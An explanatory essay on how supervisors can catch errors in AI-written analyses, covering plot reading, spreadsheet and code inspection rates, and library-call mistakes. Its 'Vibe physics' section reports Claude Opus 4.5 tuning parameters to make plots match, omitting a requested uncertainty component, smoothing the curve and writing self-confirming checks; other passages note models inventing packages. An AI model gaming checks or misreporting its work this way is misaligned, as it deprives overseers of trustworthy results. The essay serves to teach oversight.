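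Some of the attempted repairs could have created new mirages. One system of AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the whole row when a postcode contained letters, although another agent in the system flagged the deletion. The resulting chart would have looked normal but left out a call. The experiment was small and used models that are no longer the strongest, so it is better evidence of which kinds of error are hard to find than of how often current models miss them.

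### Expectations

People can also miss something obvious in a plot because they are looking for something else. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a waving gorilla. They asked one group of students to test three specific hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and to report any other conclusions. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data.

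Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 14 (74%) missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 (36%) without them. Those with hypotheses often missed it because they never plotted the data, since statistical tests alone could answer their questions. A supervisor who reads only the AI's answers to the questions it was asked could make the same mistake.

The experiment was small, and its p-value of 0.034 is only moderate evidence. Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the counts for Bayesian Spectacles in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found that the data were about six times as likely if hypotheses made students more likely to miss the gorilla as they would be if hypotheses made no difference.

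*The data-hypothesis relationship*, a published reply, raises a different objection, that finding an irrelevant gorilla is not much like making a scientific discovery. This is a fair criticism of Yanai and Lercher's conclusion about research, but it matters less for error checking. Real measurements of people's steps don't form a gorilla, so anyone who saw it would know the data were fake.

Expectations also affect how people interpret plots they do look at. In a second experiment, described in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed 171 computer science students the same plot of invented data on wealth and happiness. In the plot, richer people were less happy overall but happier within each age group. Of the 119 students who had said beforehand that they expected wealth and happiness to rise together, 42 (35%) concluded from the plot that wealth leads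 to happiness, compared with 7 of the 52 (13%) who had expected the opposite. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

AI models had a severe version of this problem until recently. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) describes a test that secretly alters well-known datasets so that the plots contradict what a model has learned to expect. The best model of March 2025 described 9% of these plots correctly, and Claude Fable 5 reached 73% in June 2026.

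AI agents still struggled to notice subtle flaws in a follow-up test by Posit (2026), which makes data analysis software. In the test, an agent makes plots during an ordinary-looking session, and one plot contains a realistic flaw, such as readings from a stuck sensor or two swapped columns. The agent scores a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it when asked what it sees. The best score in July 2026 was 16%. The models usually reported flaws that were slightly more obvious, so Posit attributes the low scores to weak vision rather than reluctance to mention problems.

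Some agents added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and those agents seemed much less likely to notice the flaw. Posit expects an attentive human analyst to do better than the models, though it did not report measuring this.

### A physics paper whose plots looked right

In all these experiments, the plot showed whatever was in the data. A supervisor of an AI agent often has less evidence, because the same agent does the calculation, draws the plot and decides when the plot is finished. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website by a Harvard physicist, describes how this can go wrong.

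In December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a research calculation, using only text prompts and never editing a file. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve without AI. When electrons collide with positrons, particles spray out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape. It runs from 0, for two narrow jets in opposite directions, to 1, for an even spray in all directions. The simplest approximation allows only three outgoing particles, which limits C to 3/4, so the predicted curve drops abruptly to zero there. Allowing a fourth particle gives a curve that rises to infinity just above 3/4. The task was to add up the terms that cause this problem in all the further approximations and get a smooth curve.

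Claude ran an established simulation program, EVENT2, and compared its output with the new theory. Claude had trouble with factors of two and with histogram bins, but after a few tries the theory agreed with the simulation very well. By the end of the third day it had written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right to Schwartz, and the plots matched his expectations.

Then he read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. When he questioned one term, Claude admitted it had been "just masking the problem."

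Claude corrected these mistakes over the next couple of days, until it could find no more. It also drew a plot with an uncertainty band, which is supposed to show how far the curve moves when the physicist varies certain energy scales in the calculation. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of variation, but Claude left one out because it decided that one was too large. It then altered the curve to make it look smoother. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope, and no one could have told from it that part of the uncertainty was missing.

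The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. The formula splits the prediction into factors for the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz did not spot this logic error at first, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude corrected it once he told it to derive the jet factor from first principles.

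He then took Claude through the standard cross-checks in the field, and each exposed more bugs in the equations or the code. One check changes an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation, which should leave the prediction the same. Another expands the new formula term by term to see whether it reproduces known, simpler results. Claude could run each check in about five minutes but had not known which ones to run.

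Even these checks can pass when the work is wrong if the system being checked designs them. In one case, Claude wrote code that multiplied the known simpler result by a correction factor, so setting the factor to 1 gave back the simpler result whether or not the physics was right. Claude also wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. Schwartz had other AI models check the work, but all of them missed some terms.

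Getting the results right took about a week. The published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), credits Claude with all the calculations. Its final plot looks similar to the one with the faked uncertainty band, but Schwartz says the final one is correct. An expert could not have told the two plots apart by checking whether the curve had the expected shape.

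The case is a supervisor's account of a single project. The supervisor did not count the errors, so the catch rate is unknown. Claude has also improved since version 4.5, but any model's plot of its own work is not independent evidence if the model can keep adjusting the work until the plot looks right.

Suppose 40% of calculations are wrong, and comparing them with a simulation flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The residual error rate, which is the share of passing calculations that are wrong, is then 12.3%. Now suppose the AI sees each mismatch before the supervisor does, and in three quarters of the wrong calculations that would have been flagged, it adjusts something until the curves agree without fixing the error. The comparison now catches only 20% of the wrong calculations, and the residual error rate rises to 36%. The supervisor sees more plots with good agreement,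 but each is weaker evidence that the calculation is right.

People wrote EVENT2 long before Claude existed, so the comparison could have been a strong test. But Claude could change the theory's parameters after seeing the simulation, which made the test much weaker. People do this too, and Yanai and Lercher warn researchers not to stop looking for errors once the expected pattern appears. An agent that works through many versions in an hour has far more chances to stop at one that looks right.

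A separate reader only partly solves the problem. In *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025), a second AI model checks an agent's plots against criteria for the subject, and the agent uses the result to correct its work. This can catch a curve with the wrong shape, but the second model has only the picture, so it could not have detected that Claude had left out part of the uncertainty.

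### Making a plot more informative

An AI agent can redraw a plot in seconds, so a supervisor can ask for several versions. The following steps address the failures described above.

- Plot the raw points before adding averages or fitted lines. If the dots overlap, make them fainter or smaller, or shift them slightly so that repeated values become visible.
- Draw histograms with several bin widths. For 50 points, 7, 14 and 28 bins would be a reasonable set. Narrow bins help to reveal gaps and spikes, while a smoother density plot helps with outliers.
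- Plot the number of records behind each bar or point. This would expose the missing countries in the energy data.
- Plot the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the fitted curve. If a curve rises from 0 to 1,000 and is wrong by 10, the error is 1 millimetre high on a plot 10 centimetres tall. On a residual plot of the same height that runs from −20 to 20, it is 2.5 centimetres high. Correct residuals should scatter around zero without a pattern.
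- Simulate several correct datasets and hide the real plot among them, as Correll and colleagues did. If someone who has not seen the real plot can pick it out, it differs from what the simulation assumed. The cause may be an error or a genuine feature of the data.
- Damage a copy of the data on purpose and redraw the plot. McNutt and colleagues automated a version of this test. If deleting a tenth of the records leaves the picture unchanged, the plot could not have revealed that they were missing.
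- Fix the parameters, the bins and the rule for the uncertainty band before the AI compares its result with the reference. Ask for a record of every later change.
- Draw the most important plot again from the saved results, with a separate tool. This can reveal that the AI smoothed a curve while plotting it, but not that the saved results are themselves wrong.

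## Reading formulas and code line by line

A plot of wrong results can look exactly like a plot of right ones. To find out how the results were calculated, a supervisor has to read the spreadsheet's formulas or the program's code. The thorough way to do this is inspection, which means going through the formulas cell by cell, or the code line by line, to look for errors. Inspection can reveal errors too small to stand out in a total or a chart. The reader needs to know how to calculate the answer, but doesn't need to know beforehand what it should be.

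The best measurements come from spreadsheets, because researchers can give many people the same small task with one right answer.

### Errors per cell and errors per total

The cell error rate is the share of spreadsheet cells in which somebody made an error, excluding cells that are wrong only because they use a number from another wrong cell. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average rate of 3.9% for 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. Four large sets of industry inspection records, including 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, show 1.9 to 3.7 errors per 100 lines of code, not counting errors the inspectors missed.

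A low rate per cell still produces many wrong totals, because a total usually depends on a chain of cells. If each cell has a probability c of containing an error, and errors occur independently, a total that depends on N cells is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − c)^N

At a cell error rate of 3.9%, a total that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of being wrong, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. If an inspector finds and corrects 60% of the errors, the error rate falls to 1.56%, but the 25-cell total is still wrong about a third of the time and the 100-cell total 79% of the time. The inspector would have to catch about 99% of the errors to reduce the 100-cell total's chance of being wrong to 5%. These calculations overstate the risk in one respect, because they assume that every error changes the total.

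Audits of real spreadsheets also find errors in most of them when auditors examine them closely. Panko counts 85 spreadsheets that auditors examined intensively, often for several days each, and the auditors found errors in 94% of them. Panko's earlier survey, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), covers seven field audits that found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from one tax audit that recorded only errors large enough to require a further payment. Audits from 1997 onwards, which mostly used better methods, found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets.

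### How many errors a careful reader finds

People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them afterwards. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, under conditions meant to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then went through the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, which raised the catch rate to 83%. The groups improved only by pooling errors their members had already found. No group found a new error, and one left out an error that a member had found alone.

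The figure for individuals is typical. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reports a pooled catch rate of 63% for eight experiments with 982 participants. Panko's later count gives 60% for nine experiments with more than 1,000 people.

All of these averages depend on which errors the experimenters planted. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) instead used errors that people had made by accident. Students had built a two-year income forecast for a company, and 44 of their spreadsheets contained a total of 97 errors. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it contained errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), so the averages from planted errors don't seem to be far off.

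### Catch rates by type of error

The detection rate varied widely by type of error. Aurigemma and Panko divided the students' errors into execution errors, where the builder entered the right plan wrongly, and planning errors, where the plan itself was wrong. Execution errors correspond roughly to mechanical errors, and planning errors to logic errors and many omissions. Inspectors found 69% of the execution errors and 48% of the planning errors. (The paper describes four errors as unclassifiable but assigns all 97 to a type, so both rates are approximate.) Planning errors made up 84% of the total.

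Other studies rank the error types in the same order. Panko's survey reports that inspectors in the 1999 experiment caught nearly 90% of mechanical errors in short formulas, but far smaller shares of logic errors, of omissions, and of mechanical errors in long formulas. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough catch rates from several studies: 85% to 99% for slips such as mistyping or pointing to the wrong cell, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions.

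The most detailed results come from an experiment by Anderson (2004), which the 2010 paper by Aurigemma and Panko reproduces. Anderson asked 65 people, who averaged 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience, to find 15 seeded errors. They caught 37% on average. The table shows some of the errors, with the type of each added.

| Seeded error | Type | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | Omission | 58% |
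| Sum includes extra cells | Mechanical | 57% |
| Operations in the wrong order | Logic | 57% |
| "25" typed instead of the cell reference C25 | Mechanical | 55% |
| Sum covers only part of its range | Mechanical | 52% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | Logic | 38% |
| Mistyped number in the data | Mechanical | 32% |
| Formula sums values that it should not | Logic | 17% |
| Number stored as text | Mechanical | 15% |
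| Faulty use of VLOOKUP | Logic | 6% |

Four in ten people missed even the easiest error. A mistyped number was harder to find than a mistyped reference, probably because a wrong number looks as plausible as a right one unless the reader has the original data. VLOOKUP is a built-in function that finds a value in a table, and a reader who doesn't know exactly how it behaves cannot tell when it is misused. The same applies to library calls in code.

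Anderson's participants caught the omission more often than any other error in the table. It was a variable missing from a formula they could otherwise read. Panko's estimate of nearly zero is for a different kind of omission, where something is missing from the whole model and no cell would lead a reader to look for it.

An experiment that Panko describes shows how natural such an omission can look. Participants had to calculate the cost of building a wall. The instructions specified a crew of two working three eight-hour days, which is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Many participants left out one of the three numbers. A formula that multiplies 3 days by 8 hours by the hourly wage looks complete but halves the labour cost, and only a reader who goes back to the instructions will notice that the crew had two members.

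In another experiment, 45% of the errors that people made while building a spreadsheet were logic errors, 23% were mechanical errors and 31% were omissions. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of the mechanical errors, 50% of the logic errors and none of the omissions, in line with Panko's rough figures. Out of 100 errors, the inspector would find about 43 and miss about 56, of which 31 would be omissions. Inspection would therefore raise the share of omissions from 31% to about 55%, so a supervisor of inspected work should worry mainly about what is missing.

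*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reviews an experiment in which people with accounting expertise found more errors in spreadsheets, while people with spreadsheet expertise found errors faster but did not find more. In another experiment it reviews, participants who could see the formulas did no better than participants who saw only the resulting numbers. Perhaps most people who could see the formulas did not read them carefully, or the seeded errors were visible in the numbers alone.

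### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Powell and colleagues also tested inspection on 50 spreadsheets that organisations were already using. The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates with about ten hours of training. They found errors in 47 of the spreadsheets. They found 483 separate errors in total, affecting 1.79% of all formula cells. More than a third of the errors were numbers typed directly into a formula, which is risky but doesn't always make the result wrong.

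Before reading the formulas, the auditors ran a program that maps each worksheet, marking every cell as a label, a number or a formula and showing which formulas are copies of a neighbour. A cell that breaks the pattern stands out, such as a typed number in the middle of a column of formulas. The auditors found 44% of their errors from the maps, another 37% with automated tests for suspicious cells, and 18% by reading the remaining formulas, a share that would have been higher if reading had come first.

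The map was quick to use and rarely raised false alarms. The main set of automated tests was much less precise, with 90% of its flags pointing to cells without errors, and it missed 64% of the cells with errors. Automated tests did even worse on the slow-cooker spreadsheets. Five students who already knew where the errors were ran two checking programs and judged whether each error had received a useful flag. They counted five useful flags out of 970 opportunities.

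Part of the difference may come from the kinds of error in each sample, and part from errors that the auditors missed. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and could not question the people who had built it. Of the errors they found, 13 (fewer than 3%) were omissions, compared with 31% in the laboratory experiment. Professional spreadsheet builders may omit less than students do, but auditors who don't know what a spreadsheet is for are also unlikely to notice what it lacks.

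In a second study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), the auditors did talk to the builders. Two researchers independently examined each of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and raised 381 issues. The builders confirmed 117 as errors, fewer than a third. The rest were poor practice or not errors at all, so even a trained reader raises many false alarms without the builder's help. Nine of the spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, including all five from a small consulting company whose staff designed and documented their work carefully.

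Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on the results. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell contained the same number as the right one. Reading is the only low-effort check that could catch such an error before somebody changes one of the two numbers. Among the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10%. A rough estimate would almost never reveal a change that small. Four changed the result by more than 100%, and the largest error in dollars exceeded $100 million.

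### Confidence in one's own spreadsheet

People who build spreadsheets tend to think their own work is right. In one experiment in Panko's 2000 survey, people who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that it contained an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the spreadsheets contained one. When the experimenters later told the class this and asked who thought they were in the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. The students in the 1999 inspection experiment were also overconfident about the errors they had caught in someone else's spreadsheet.

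Finding errors may itself produce some of this confidence. A reader who finds three of five errors remembers finding them but doesn't know about the other two. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (2007) found no evidence for the common assumption that a quick look will at least catch the worst mistakes, and cites two studies in which people were poor at recognising even serious errors.

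### Five missing countries

The best-known error of this kind is in a spreadsheet by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), they reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figures and could not. He asked for the spreadsheet behind them, and in 2013 he, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published what they had found in it. A formula that should have averaged 20 rows, one for each country, stopped after 15, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

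Anyone could have seen this mechanical error by clicking on the cell, although only about half of Anderson's participants caught a similar one. Readers could not have detected it from the published result alone. Average growth of −0.1% was surprising but not impossible, and economists had no independent estimate precise enough to rule it out.

Herndon and his co-authors calculated that average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%. The faulty range explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference from the published figure. The rest came mainly from leaving out years of data for some countries and from giving every country the same weight, so that a single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the range was wrong but defended their weighting. A reader could find the range error from the formulas alone, but had to know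 the underlying data and have a view on the method to judge the other two problems.

Reviewers of scientific papers seldom open the code files. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including reviews by AI models. Gemini 3.0 had found a problem in one paper's code that, if the code was correct, would make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist who assessed this finding said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find it.

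### Inspecting code

Software companies have used formal inspections since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan developed a method for them at IBM. A team first learns what the program is supposed to do, then goes through the code together, covering about 100 statements in a session of at most two hours. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) put the catch rate for one such round at 60% to 80%.

People who read code alone do much worse. In Glenford Myers's 1978 paper *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 highly experienced professionals each used one of seven methods to search a small program for errors. Reading the code was as effective as testing it on a computer, but individuals differed enormously, and each method was better at finding some kinds of error than others. Panko lists this among several experiments in which readers usually caught 40% of the errors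 or fewer. In another, individuals caught 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three caught 44%.

Panko's summaries differ on the share of errors that a lone reader of code finds. The 2016 summary gives 20% to 40%, and the 2008 summary gives 40% to 60%. Panko lists more experiments in support of the lower range. Code may be harder to inspect than a spreadsheet because a spreadsheet shows each formula's result, while the reader of a program has to imagine the values that each line will work with.

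### Reading speed and the size of the task

Code inspectors can cover about 100 to 200 lines an hour. Aurigemma and Panko report that the share of errors caught falls rapidly above that speed and also falls when a session goes on too long.

AI systems produce far more code than anyone can read at the recommended pace. The median change in *FeatureArc*, 426 lines, would take two to four hours to inspect, and the 21,000-line tool that Leith audited would take 105 to 210 hours. A supervisor who skims 426 lines in five minutes reads about 5,100 lines an hour, at least 25 times the recommended pace.

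Reading only the complicated parts saves time, but it can miss most of the errors. Panko (2008) points out that long formulas are more likely to be wrong but that short ones are much more numerous. Suppose a spreadsheet has 10 long formulas, each with a 10% chance of an error, and 190 short ones, each with a 2% chance. On average, the long formulas will contain 1.0 errors and the short ones 3.8. A reader who checks only the long formulas and catches 60% of their errors will find, on average, 0.6 of the 4.8 errors, or an eighth.

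### Security flaws

The share of errors a reader catches also depends on what they are looking for. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Most were professional developers, and 105 had at least three years of experience. The participants did not know the experiment was about security.

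Each version of the code had one security flaw, because the program didn't check what the user entered. One version pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type text that changed the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. The other version accepted any whole number as an amount, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. Both versions also had an ordinary bug that made the program mishandle an unusual case.

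After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a security flaw, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Error | Reviewers | Found at first | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 65 (81%) |
| Unchecked amount | 66 | 14 (21%) | 21 (32%) |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 76 (52%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% as the initial figure for the unchecked amount, but the counts give 21%.) Both flaws are the same kind of omission, and a similar fix would remove either. But SQL injection leaves a pattern in the code that reviewers have learned to recognise, whereas to find the unchecked amount they had to ask what would happen if someone entered a negative number. Even after the warning, two thirds of the reviewers whose code had the unchecked amount never found it. Some had stopped looking because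 they mistook the ordinary bug for the flaw.

On the second look, after the warning had turned their attention to security, none of the reviewers found the ordinary bug. Many of those who found a security flaw only on the second look said they had been concentrating on other things the first time. A supervisor who reads AI-written code to see whether it does its job is in much the same position as these reviewers before the warning. This is a particular problem because nearly half of the security flaws that Bai and colleagues confirmed in AI-written code were omissions.

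In an earlier experiment, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so apparent skill at finding errors may partly be a greater readiness to flag things.

### What ordinary code review finds

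In everyday code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Many of the resulting comments and edits have little to do with whether the program works. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Beller and others in which most of the changes made after a review were to things like structure and documentation, and 15% affected how the program behaved. In Beller's own summary, the share affecting behavior is about a quarter. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments were about possible security flaws.

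These shares show that a reviewer can make many useful comments without having checked the logic, though they are not catch rates. A reader can see a readability problem in a single line, but often has to work through what several lines do together to find a logic error.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human code with the output of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Problems that make code hard to maintain were more concentrated in the human code. If newer models still follow this pattern, AI-written code has fewer of the maintainability problems that reviewers mostly comment on and more of the security vulnerabilities that they often miss.

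### Reading code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they believe that an AI wrote it. In the study, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added faults to it. Some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, along with the supposed prompt. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

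Participants spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-generated. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage, but there was no real difference for very short passages. The label also made no difference to how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest detailed reading, and long jumps suggest skimming. Many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the measurements showed only that they had spent more time on it.

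The label did change what some participants looked for. Twelve said they had judged the AI code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logic errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Several participants also treated the prompt as a list of requirements, and one engineer's eyes moved back and forth between the prompt and the code. This habit may be more useful to a supervisor, because comparing the code with the prompt is one of the few ways to notice an omission by reading, if the prompt mentioned the missing item.

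The researchers did not count how many of the faults the participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Sessions lasted up to ten minutes per file, so participants read a file of average length at a rate of at least 460 lines an hour, more than twice the upper limit for careful inspection.

A larger experiment also does not give a catch rate. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who asked GPT-4o-mini to write short programs in C. Whenever the model's program was correct, the system secretly tried to replace it with a version containing a small, realistic bug. Students edited the code directly more often when the bug was planted than when their own prompt had caused the error, and their next attempt succeeded more often.

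But they had been warned that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the system ran the code against hidden tests and displayed the failures, so they knew something was wrong before they had to find it. A supervisor gets no such signal when an error is silent. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points to another difference. Programmers have to understand code before they can change it themselves, but a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it.

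The older catch rates come from people who were looking for errors in small pieces of human work and read every line or cell. Braz and colleagues even excluded participants who had skipped or skimmed the review. The rates of about 60% for spreadsheets and 20% to 40% for code are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for someone who skims AI-written work. If skimming catches 10% of program errors (a guess) and raises false alarms on 5% of correct programs, an initial error rate of 20% falls only to 19.1% among the programs that pass.

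## Checking the library calls

Reading every line of a long program takes hours, so a supervisor with five minutes has to choose which lines to read, and the library calls are a sensible choice. These are lines that run ready-made code written by others, for example to sort a table or fit a curve. A short data analysis may contain only ten or so, and their names show roughly which method the AI used. Most are also documented, so the supervisor can look up what a call does instead of working it out.

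This check does not cover the AI's own code between the library calls. It is also unlikely to reveal a missing call, such as one that removes duplicate records.

### Four questions about each call

A library call is right only if the function exists and suits the task. Its arguments, which are the values and options the code passes to it, also have to be right, as do the defaults for any options the code leaves out. The data has to be in the form the function requires.

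| Question | Example of an error | What a glance at the call reveals | What happens when the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the function exist? | An invented package name | Little, because invented names look plausible | It usually stops |
| Is it the right function? | An average where the task needs a median | The error, if the reader knows the method | It usually gives a normal-looking result |
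| Are the arguments and defaults right? | A standard deviation that divides by the wrong number | A wrong value in plain sight, but not a wrong default | It sometimes stops |
| Is the data in the right form? | Degrees where the function needs radians | Nothing, unless a variable's name gives the form away | It sometimes stops |

A glance is therefore most useful for spotting a wrong method. Running the program is a better way to check whether a function exists, but neither check reliably catches errors in defaults or data.

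### Two standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. The numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 have an average of 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 32. By default, NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, divides this sum by the number of values, while pandas, a Python library for tables, divides it by one less than that number.

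- NumPy: √(32/8) = 2.00
- pandas: √(32/7) = 2.14

Both calls look correct, and they can even be identical. The line `x.std()` works in both libraries, but it returns 2.00 if `x` is a NumPy array and 2.14 if `x` is a pandas column.

Both defaults are valid. Dividing by 8 is right if the eight numbers are the whole group of interest, and dividing by 7 is the usual choice if they are a sample from a larger group. In *Standard Deviation (std)*, a post on NumPy's mailing list, Molden (2014) defended the difference, arguing that pandas should match statistical software such as SPSS, while NumPy is also used for many calculations that don't need the correction.

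The difference shrinks as the data grows, from 6.9% for eight values to 0.5% for 100. *Which Standard Deviation?* gives an example with ten values, where the results are 2.87 and 3.03. A rough estimate would not reveal a gap this small, but the gap can still change a conclusion. In the list of eight numbers, the value 9 is 2.00 standard deviations above the average with NumPy and 1.87 with pandas. A rule that flags values at least two standard deviations from the average would flag it only with NumPy.

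Regular users can miss this difference for years. In *Numpy vs. Pandas* (2017), a programmer describes learning about it after long use of both libraries, even though the pandas documentation mentioned its default at least three times.

### A join and an angle

A join combines two tables by matching the values in a shared column, called the key. Suppose customers A, B and C have placed orders worth $100, $200 and $300, and the AI joins the orders to a table of addresses. Customer B has moved and appears in that table twice. The joined table has four rows because B's order appears twice, so the total rises from $600 to $800.

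The code might be `orders.merge(addresses, on="customer")`, which is correct if each customer has one address. The problem is in the data, so reading the line won't reveal it, but comparing the row counts before and after the join would.

The program can also check this itself, using the optional `validate` setting of the pandas merge command, which tests whether the keys are unique. The program stops with an error if the keys are not as specified, as Daily Dose of DS's *A Lesser-Known Feature of the Merge Method in Pandas* explains. Without this setting, pandas duplicates the rows and continues.

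Joins can also lose rows. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. In one task that Yan and colleagues examined, an agent's inner join silently dropped a whole year of data.

Angles cause a similar problem. Python's sine function works in radians, in which a half turn is π rather than 180. A straight 100-metre cable at 30° to the ground rises 50 metres. If the code passes the number 30 without converting it, the answer is −98.8 metres, which nobody would accept. At 45°, however, the faulty code gives 85.1 metres instead of 70.7, and a rough estimate would rarely reveal that 20% error. Software that compares only dimensions would also miss the error, because degrees and radians both measure angles.

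### Invented packages

Invented packages are the best-measured of these errors. A package is ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In a study presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

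Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models gave 199,840 answers, and Churilov checked the suspicious package names against the live registries in November 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers included at least one invented package. Commercial models have therefore improved little since 2024 in the share of packages they invent, but DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the test, has caught up with them at 4.8%.

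Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented 24.7% of Python package names on average. Retrieving relevant information before the models answered reduced the average to 11.5%.

Readers can't count on noticing an invented name. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those differ from a real package's name by a single character. Searching the registry is more reliable, but it can raise false alarms, because some Python packages have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, code imports scikit-learn as `sklearn`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such names as inventions. Correcting this and some smaller mistakes lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about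 a fifth.

A reader can save time by skipping familiar names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which analysed code that AI models wrote for real users, found that names appearing in hundreds of snippets were never made up.

Sometimes the user supplies the wrong name. In one test from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asked for help with a package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models responded as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 provided an installation command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. Another model attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft. Even a detailed AI description of a package is therefore no evidence that the package exists.

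### Real functions used wrongly

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, studied calls to individual functions. They hid either the function's name or its arguments in existing Python and Java code and had three models fill the gap. They then examined a sample of the answers that differed from the original code.

When GitHub Copilot chose a different Python function, 33% of the functions it chose did not exist, 25% existed but did the wrong job, and 27% were acceptable alternatives. When its arguments differed, the most common problem was a missing item (29%). The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are probably out of date, but they show that a call to a real function can still be wrong in several ways.

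One of the wrong functions was in code meant to find the farthest point from a given position. The code needed the length of a vector, but the model chose "abs", which removes the minus sign from each coordinate. For the vector (3, −4), it returns (3, 4) instead of 5. Because "abs" is short for absolute value, a reader could easily take it for a distance.

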